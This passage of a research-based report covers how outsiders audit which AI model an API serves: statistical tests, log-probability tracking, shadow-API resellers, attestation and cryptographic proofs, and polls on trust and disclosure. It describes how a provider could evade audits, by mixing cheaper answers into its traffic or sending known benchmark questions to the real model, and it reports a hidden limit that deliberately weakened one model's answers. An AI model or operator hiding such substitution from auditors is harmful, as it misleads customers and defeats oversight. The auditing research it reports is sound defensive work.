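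Fallbacks can also make people think that a model has got worse. After a period of unavailability, Fable 5 returned on July 1 on the condition that it had a new classifier. Its score on a set of 12 debugging tasks then fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026) explained in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that only three of the tasks had reached Fable 5. The classifier had sent the other nine to a different model because they seemed related to security, and the benchmark gave each of those a zero. People online said that the model had been caged.

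Perfect scores on three out of 12 equally weighted tasks would give only 25.0, so the benchmark must have used a slightly different formula. But a result that close to the maximum suggests that Fable 5 did very well on the tasks it received. Programmers still had a legitimate complaint, because Saxton found that ordinary words such as "fix" could set off the classifier. Their service had become worse, although the model hadn't changed. Unlike with the hidden limit, people could discover what had happened within days.

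Anthropic has kept the visible notices. Its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 says that users see a message when the model switches and that Anthropic labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The page says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of text they didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that "all fallbacks are transparent" for that model too.

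There is less evidence about requests involving AI research and development, the category that caused the dispute. In the system card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic says it tested the model with Opus 5 taking over when a safeguard blocked a request in that category. The restriction therefore still existed three months after the apology, and blocked requests still went to another model. The card also reports that this fallback makes Claude's behavior slightly worse on several measures of safety because the replacement model is less well aligned, though that model is also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

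Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model it released in November 2026, says that safeguards send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. It doesn't mention AI development. Anthropic may have dropped that restriction or left it off a page written mainly for buyers. Nothing suggests that the company has gone back to secretly weakening answers. But the launch announcement for Fable 5 also listed only the visible safeguards, so customers now have reason to check the system card as well as the product page.

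## How outsiders test which model is being served, 2024 to 2026

Users often notice real problems, but an impression can't show whether a provider has changed a model, and a short test usually can't either. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a change lowers this to 75%. The number of questions a tester needs in each run, before and after, is about:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

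Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of catching a real change, known as the test's power. This gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 independent questions in each run.

With 100 questions in each run, chance alone often produces a gap of 5 points. The gap would have to reach about 12 points to count as evidence, so a tester would detect a real fall of 5 points only about one time in seven. Asking the same questions in both runs makes a fall easier to detect. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right, about 470 questions would be enough to detect the fall. According to its critics, the 2026 benchmark post about Claude Code lacked this advantage because its two runs used different tasks.

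Compression often has a much smaller effect than 5 points. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with versions compressed to 8 bits. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and its compressed version scored 77.84%. By the same formula, a tester would need about 247,000 questions to detect that difference reliably, but MMLU has about 14,000. On a harder science test, the compressed version scored higher. Most customers might not mind a loss this small, but a benchmark score can't show which version a host is running when the difference is so slight.

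### Comparing two batches of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether two batches of text could have come from the same model, without judging whether the answers are right. An auditor sends prompts to an API, runs the same prompts on a trusted copy of the model, and compares the outputs. The provider only has to return text, as it would for any customer.

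In their main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the models continued each one for up to 50 tokens. The researchers collected about 10 continuations per prompt from each side. They then took pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If one model wrote everything, a continuation from the API should match the trusted ones about as well as it matches others from the API. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

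distance = (average match within the trusted batch) + (average match within the API batch) − 2 × (average match between the batches)

To see how large a distance could arise by chance, an auditor can pool the two batches, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate the distance. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the batches differ.

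The test had a median power of 77.4% against several altered versions of five open models. Some versions were compressed, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, though few customers would care about that difference.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Meta Llama models as served by one of nine companies. The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

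The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's sample continuations were more alike than those from Meta's weights, but the cause may have been a different sampling setting rather than different weights. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

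A model can also fail a test for a trivial reason. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the same test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only about 21% of trials.

### How a provider could avoid detection

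Cai and colleagues checked which methods would still work against a provider that was trying to save money without getting caught. Several failed on compression alone:

- Asking a model what it is usually reveals its family and developer, but correct answers about its size or compression came less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model to call itself Llama made even the family name unreliable.
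- A classifier trained on writing style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When it had to separate original models from compressed ones, its accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is no better than tossing a coin.
- Setting randomness to zero and looking for identical text also failed. Across 100 questions, answers from various APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy, because differences in hardware and software can change the text even when the weights are the same.

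Gao and colleagues' test did worse here than in the original paper. On the smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that version. It did better on larger models, but its performance fell when the researchers simulated a provider that mixed answers from the real and compressed models. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance.

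Mixing hides substitution so well because the distance in the formula is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers. When the provider substitutes 20% of answers, the distance is only 4% of what it would be if it substituted all of them, but the provider still saves money on a fifth of its traffic.

A provider could also recognize the test by keeping a list of well-known benchmark questions, then send those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Zhu and colleagues designed their method to make this harder. It uses ordinary questions from real ChatGPT conversations and asks the API each question only once.

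In their method, the auditor collects 100 answers to each question from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores each of these answers, and the API's answer, by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the API is running the same model, its ranks across many questions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Too many ranks near one end, or in the middle, suggest a different model.

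Zhu and colleagues averaged the method's detection rate over every possible share of substituted answers. For compressed 4-bit versions of three models, the average was between 39% and 64%. For the more mildly compressed 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the method could not detect them. The method was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with an average between 86% and 90%.

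### Watching an API for changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current outputs with earlier ones, without needing a trusted copy of the model. The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the most likely tokens.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each API the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process different requests together. The researchers therefore averaged many replies and calculated:

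S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

In laboratory tests on small open models, this method could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a 100-question algebra test. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

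The researchers followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. Frequent testing creates its own problem: with a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests of 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day. The researchers therefore recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule surely missed small changes, but it still left 37 suspected ones:

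| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 13 | 3.0 | 1 |

OpenAI's result is fairly good evidence that the company kept the tracked API models stable. At the average rate for all providers, one would expect about six changes in 6.9 years of tracking. But the result doesn't cover ChatGPT, which has its own system prompts and routing.

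Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. People often choose these models because the weights can't change after release, but that protects only those who run the model themselves. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably altered the tokenizer and not the model.

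The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Providers can also hinder testing unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

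A later method needs only the model's text output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. When two are tied, tiny variations in the server's arithmetic determine which one it chooses, so the same prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the prompt then gives the same token every time.

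To find such prompts, the researchers sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They chose five for each endpoint and sent each one three times per check. If nothing has changed and both tokens are equally likely, a single prompt will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts will do so in only about one check in 1,000.

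Over 23 days, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one from Together AI's public changelog, which showed that on January 29, 2026 the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others, both involving DeepSeek V3, may have been similar redirections. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found no suitable prompts for about a fifth, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

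### Allowing for honest differences

Honest companies also serve the same model in different ways. They choose different sampling settings, discourage repetition to different degrees, or add a default system prompt. A strict test will wrongly flag some of them for substitution. If an auditor loosens the test enough to let them all pass, it may miss a provider that is substituting a cheaper model.

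Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed a way around this in October 2026. Their idea is that an unusual setting tends to shift all of a provider's answers together, while partial substitution adds a few strange answers to an otherwise normal batch. The auditor sends 200 ordinary questions and runs a trusted copy of the model over each answer to see how surprising its tokens are. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gave it. Each answer gets a score:

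z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then recalculates the scores at different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift that affects the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. To set the limit, the researchers generated answers themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most lenient of the resulting thresholds.

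For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, this limit was 5 out of 200, so the auditor would catch a substitution only if at least six answers stood out. A provider that substituted 10% of its answers would send about 20 from the wrong model.

The researchers collected 143,955 responses. They tested 26 endpoints they considered honest, which served either Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing in real answers from cheaper or older models. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The three weaker results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model:

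| Model substituted for Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of answers | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate stayed at 0% with 400 requests, and 25% substitution raised it only to 7%. So the method can miss an older version of the same model almost completely, depending on how it is served. The low false-alarm rate is also reliable only if the endpoints classed as honest really were. The researchers identified them from the providers' documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody inspected the weights.

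A flagged endpoint may still be running the right model. One Qwen host openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers, so a customer worried about heavy compression would need a different test.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The researchers adjusted the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues to accept the same honest configurations. On short answers, neither test caught the main substitute for each model at 10% substitution. The researchers adapted the older tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result fits Cai and colleagues' earlier finding about mixed answers.

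*AgentProv* (2026) describes a similar comparison for AI agents, based on which tools they choose rather than the text they write. This could be useful for auditing a programming agent, whose decision to read a file or run a test matters more than its wording.

### Closed models

Tests can show whether a provider is running the right model only if the tester has a trusted copy of it. Anyone with enough hardware can run their own copy of Qwen or Llama, but outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-6. For closed models, the best available substitute is the developer's own API, which auditors can use to check resellers.

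Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test designed to identify models from their answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's API, but about 37% through the shadow APIs.

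Worse answers could also come from an unstable service, so Zhang and colleagues report signs of substitution only when the answers match a specific other model. They say even a match doesn't prove which model was running or what the operator intended. The findings still cast doubt on those 187 papers, because neither the researchers nor their readers can be sure which models produced the results.

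Another test of resellers uses questions about obscure facts, since models differ in which ones they answer correctly. *KBF* (2026) reports that this test caught all 155 substitutions in an experiment with 16 commercial endpoints and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine controls. But with only 16 controls, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

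None of this helps outsiders check the developer's own service. They can compare the output of Anthropic's API today with its output last month, but if the model wasn't what the company advertised from the start, both samples will match and the test won't detect the difference. The comparison also requires an earlier sample, which users who start testing after they notice a problem usually don't have.

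The test doesn't show why a service has changed or whether the change was intended. New weights, an edited system prompt and an update to the serving software can all shift the same probabilities. An outsider who had measured only the effect of Anthropic's 2025 routing error could not have told whether it was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to save money.

### Secure hardware

Providers could settle some of these questions with proof. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, a customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one, a process called attestation.

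The fingerprint can prove which model is running only if it covers both the weights and the software that runs them. Cai and colleagues point out that customers also need a trustworthy list of correct fingerprints, and open-source serving software so that they can see what the fingerprinted code does. A developer could publish a closed model's fingerprint without releasing the model. Customers could then confirm that the weights had not changed, but they could not learn the model's size or quality from the fingerprint.

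The slowdown from this protection has become fairly small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protected version processed about 1% to 3% less text in a given time. Standard software could lose 30% to 40%, mainly because it sends far more instructions to the GPU, and each one passes through an encrypted channel. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not measure the overhead of attestation or test whether the protection was secure.

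Cai and colleagues got a similar result on older Nvidia chips. Output fell by 2.9% when the server handled 64 requests at once, but by 15.4% when it handled only one. Commercial services handle many requests together, so the 2.9% figure is more relevant to them.

Meta, Microsoft and Google are building commercial services on this kind of hardware, according to *OTRO* (2026). But the technology is mainly used to keep customers' data private, and a provider can do that without telling customers which model it runs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chip designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed. That is a serious weakness when a customer wants to check up on the company that owns the machine.

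### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced the output from the input. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that proves each layer of the model separately, so many computers can work on the proof at once. The customer checks the commitment against the model the provider advertised, then checks the proofs.

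These proofs are still far too slow for a chatbot. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, estimate that they add at least 1,000 times the work of the original calculation, and cite a system that takes about 15 minutes for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, using ordinary processors and only 16 tokens of text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and even the Large version has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

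Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check, which takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider records every intermediate number in the calculation and commits to the record, so it can't alter the numbers later. The customer picks one output number at random, asks for the numbers that went into it and checks the arithmetic against the correct weights. The customer then picks one of those numbers and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the original input. If the provider ran a substantially different model, the arithmetic should fail somewhere along the path.

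The researchers tested this on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B. The method caught every model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed. But its security rests partly on these experiments, whereas a full proof checks every step. Because it is designed to catch large differences in behavior, it might miss a model that has only been mildly compressed. It also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which the developer of a closed model would probably want to keep secret.

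### What a proof of the weights leaves out

Both kinds of proof can show that certain weights produced an answer, but much of the served system lies outside the weights. If a router sends a question to a smaller model, the answer can still come with a valid proof. If the proof identifies the model, the customer will learn about the switch, but not whether the router is choosing the smaller model more often than it did last month.

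A proof can cover the system prompt, which is part of the input, but a customer who isn't allowed to see the prompt can't tell whether the provider has changed it. The harness can alter the input too. When the 2026 bug in Claude Code deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, a proof would have confirmed only that the correct weights had processed what was left.

Attestation can cover more than the weights if the provider runs its router and other software inside the protected area. Customers would still need to inspect that software to know what it does, and a signature doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. The faulty method for choosing tokens that Anthropic used in 2025 was part of its normal serving software, so it would have passed attestation.

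Deliberate changes can go undetected in the same way. A proof of the weights could have exposed the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 if Anthropic applied it by modifying the model, but not if Anthropic applied it by modifying the prompt.

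## What is known about disclosure and public trust

Very few people will ever run a statistical test on a chatbot, so most have to decide how far to trust the company behind it, often without knowing what it discloses. Polls find that many people have little trust in AI companies, especially in the United States. None of the polls described below can show whether secrecy is the reason, and only a few experiments come close.

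### What the polls measure

Someone can trust ChatGPT's answers without trusting OpenAI, or distrust AI companies as a group and still like Gemini. Polls that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things.

Two polls asked US adults how much they trust the information AI produces. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 21% said they could trust it most or almost all of the time, and 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. In the November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults used in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 50% had "some" or "a lot" of trust. Much of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters group the answers. NORC counts people with some trust as trusting, while Quinnipiac groups "some of the time" with "hardly ever". Counting people who answered "some of the time" as trusting would raise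 Quinnipiac's figure from 21% to 70%.

The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured trust in AI systems in general. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. By that definition, 46% of people were willing to trust AI (39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones).

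Other polls asked about companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall share was the same in 2024, but it rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers any business, so some people may have been thinking of their bank or employer rather than an AI developer such as OpenAI.

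In May, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The share who trusted AI companies was 14 points lower than the share who didn't. Large technology companies scored −18 and the federal government −28. Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

Morning Consult also tracks individual brands by asking whether people trust each one "to do the right thing". The results for March and April 2026 were:

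| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Change in net trust over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |

More people trusted than distrusted each of these brands, although AI companies as a group scored −14. The two questions were worded differently, and people may also judge a product they know more kindly than an industry they read about.

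Anthropic's score rose slightly in a year when the company had to explain server faults and a series of changes that had made Claude Code worse. But a national poll can hardly detect how programmers reacted to these problems, because nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and only 6% told Pew that they used Claude. Measuring how such episodes affect trust would require surveying customers before and after them.

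Trust in most AI brands is also low abroad. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini. For most other brands the figure was below 10%, mainly because people hadn't heard of them.

Two polls from the second half of 2026 are less useful here. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults held that view in late September. The trust results in her summary are about politicians, and 39% of respondents trusted neither main party to handle AI well. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of 5,154 US adults had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost unchanged since late 2024. The researchers did not draw their online sample at random, so the results are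 less certain to match the whole population.

### Why the polls can't isolate secrecy

Several polls suggest that people want more openness. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 5,835 US adults what businesses could do to reduce concerns about AI the most. Most (57%) chose transparency about how businesses use AI, and no other answer got more than 34%.

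But these questions concern a different kind of transparency. Most of the people who gave these answers would be satisfied if a bank told customers when AI had rejected their loan, even if nobody knew the model's size or the source of its training data. People are also not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

One of Morning Consult's questions comes closer. In that survey, 13% of people agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products. This figure may overstate distrust, because even the most popular of the 16 favorable statements got only 31%, and people who didn't agree with a statement may have had no view.

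Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to test what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined a belief that current laws are adequate with confidence that companies, governments and other institutions will use AI in the public interest. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge and training 0.11, and perceived risks −0.08. The model did not include how much developers disclose. Its main result is also close to circular, since people who trust institutions to use AI well are likely to trust AI. Respondents answered only once, so the study can't establish which attitude came first.

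Comparisons between groups suggest that much of the variation in trust has causes other than secrecy. OpenAI hides GPT-4's size from everyone, yet Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT of 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. According to Rutgers University, Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%, although companies had disclosed the same facts to both. Secrecy could still be lowering trust by a similar amount in every group, which these comparisons would not show.

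An experiment could test whether announcing changes to an AI service affects how much people trust it. Researchers would describe the same service to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that the company announces every change and the other that it doesn't, and compare how much each group trusted the service.

### Why people use services they say they distrust

Usage has kept growing despite the distrust:

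| Measure, US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | 33% in 2024 | 49% in February 2026 |
| Use chatbots (Laughlin) | 31% in May 2024 | 49% in April 2026 |
| Have used a major AI tool (Rutgers University) | 50% in late 2024 | 72% in mid-2026 |
| Have used AI to research a topic (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 37% in April 2025 | 51% in March 2026 |

Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the increase it found is approximate, but the other surveys also show an increase. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

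Part of the explanation is that users and skeptics are often different people. NORC found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. The survey can't show whether using AI builds trust or whether people who already trust it are more willing to try it.

Some people use AI while worrying about it, including 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey. A person can find a chatbot useful for drafting an email and still doubt that its developer protects their data. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people had faith in AI's technical ability but only 52% in its safety and ethics. Other people use AI because they have little choice. Nearly a third of employed Americans in the Rutgers survey said their job required it.

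Growing use of AI models is weak evidence that customers don't mind secrecy. Customers who dislike it can't easily avoid it by switching between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since all three keep the size and training data of their best models secret. We also don't know how fast use would have grown if people had trusted the companies more.

### When silence is a reason for suspicion

Economists have a theory of why people might think badly of a company that says nothing. Two papers published in 1981 give separate versions of it, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

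Suppose products vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every level equally common, and each seller can prove its product's quality for free. If nobody discloses anything, buyers will assume that a product is average, at 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, the remaining products average only 25, so sellers above 25 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain, and buyers can then infer that a seller who discloses nothing has a poor product.

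The argument assumes that disclosure is cheap, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that they agree on what counts as good. It also assumes that the seller can prove what it discloses, or at least cannot lie about it.

Even a moderate cost changes the result, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. Suppose disclosure costs a seller the equivalent of 20 points of quality. If every seller below some level t stays silent, buyers will assume that a silent product is worth t/2. A seller exactly at t gains nothing either way, so:

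t − 20 = t/2

This gives t = 40. Sellers between 0 and 40 all stay silent, including many whose products are far from the worst.

The theory gives little reason to be suspicious of a company that keeps a model's size secret, because publishing it could help competitors and customers don't agree that a bigger model is better. The theory applies more easily to training data, because a company with a clean source would often benefit from naming it. But naming a source can also lead to a lawsuit, even over a use that a court would later find legal, so silence doesn't prove that a company has used pirated books.

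Suspicion is more justified when a company doesn't announce changes to its service, because it could easily tell users that it had lowered a model's reasoning effort, and competitors would learn little from this. Even then, the company may not know about the change, as Microsoft apparently didn't when Azure's old software ignored customers' effort settings.

A harder problem is that customers usually can't verify a company's claim that it has never compressed its model. A company that has compressed its model can make the same claim, so an honest company can't use it to set itself apart, and the process that Grossman and Milgrom described never starts.

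People also don't always treat silence as bad news, as the theory predicts they will. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which one player could reveal a secret number or keep quiet. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, yet many of their partners guessed too high when they heard nothing. If AI customers behave similarly, some of them trust silent companies too much. The game was much simpler than buying an AI service, though, and its players had no other source of information comparable to users' online complaints about Claude.

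### Goods whose quality buyers can't judge

A second economic idea is that of "credence goods", the term Michael Darby and Edi Karni used in 1973 for products and services whose quality buyers can't properly judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. The mechanic decides what is wrong and then sells the repair, and a customer whose car now works may never learn whether it needed the new part.

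According to later economists, a seller can cheat such a customer by doing too little, doing more than the problem needs, or charging for work it didn't do.

These economists weren't writing about chatbots, and their description fits only some of what an AI company sells. A programmer can see whether code runs, but few users can tell how much reasoning a question needed. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 resembles the mechanic because it both estimates how difficult a question is and selects the model to answer it. A company that charges a fixed monthly price saves money by supplying too little reasoning, while one that charges by the token earns more by supplying too much. These incentives don't show that any company has acted on them.

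Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran laboratory experiments, published in 2011, on markets where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. Making sellers liable for inadequate work helped a great deal. Letting buyers verify which service they had received made little difference, because a buyer can get what the seller promised and still not get what they needed. This suggests that proof of which AI model answered would solve only part of the problem.

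### How far complaints should change someone's mind

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has secretly downgraded its model this month. Complaints then appear online. The user estimates that complaints would appear with probability 0.9 after a real downgrade, and with probability 0.5 without one, because people complain about popular chatbots all the time. Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

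(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.52 ≈ 9%

The complaints are almost twice as likely after a downgrade, but downgrades were rare, so the complaints should make the user only slightly more suspicious.

If the company has been caught doing this before, the user might start from a 20% chance, which the same complaints would raise to 31%. Two people can therefore read the same posts, reason equally well and disagree because they remember the company's past differently.

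A good test is worth much more than complaints. Imagine one that detects a downgrade 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time:

| Chance at the start | After complaints | After complaints and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 60% |
| 20% | 31% | 88% |

These figures assume that the test and the complaints are independent. Complaints are usually not independent of one another, because people read each other's posts and start looking for faults. The user would also have to rule out an innocent update before relying on the last column.

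The faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 were accidents, so learning about them gives the user a reason to expect complaints even when nobody has downgraded anything. If the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.7 as a result, complaints raise the chance of a downgrade from 5% to only about 6%. With the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic weakened answers on purpose. That is a good reason to start from a higher figure than 5% for requests about AI development. It is a weaker reason to do so for other requests, since the limit was narrow and Anthropic had described it in the system card.

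### Experiments on disclosure

Experiments have found that disclosure can raise trust or lower it. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied students in an online course who graded each other's essays. Software then adjusted the grades. One group saw only their final grade, a second also got an explanation of how the software worked, and a third got the explanation plus the original grades and the details of the adjustment.

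Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less than other students did, unless they got the explanation. Adding the extra detail removed this benefit, perhaps because students could then see the higher or lower grades their classmates had given them and had something new to object to. Similarly, an AI company might reassure customers by explaining why its model's answers had changed, but a long technical account might undo that. However, this was one study of grades, and the students weren't choosing whether to pay for the service.

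*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organizations that had used AI for their work, such as professors, managers and investment funds. Participants trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who didn't mention it. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't remove the effect.

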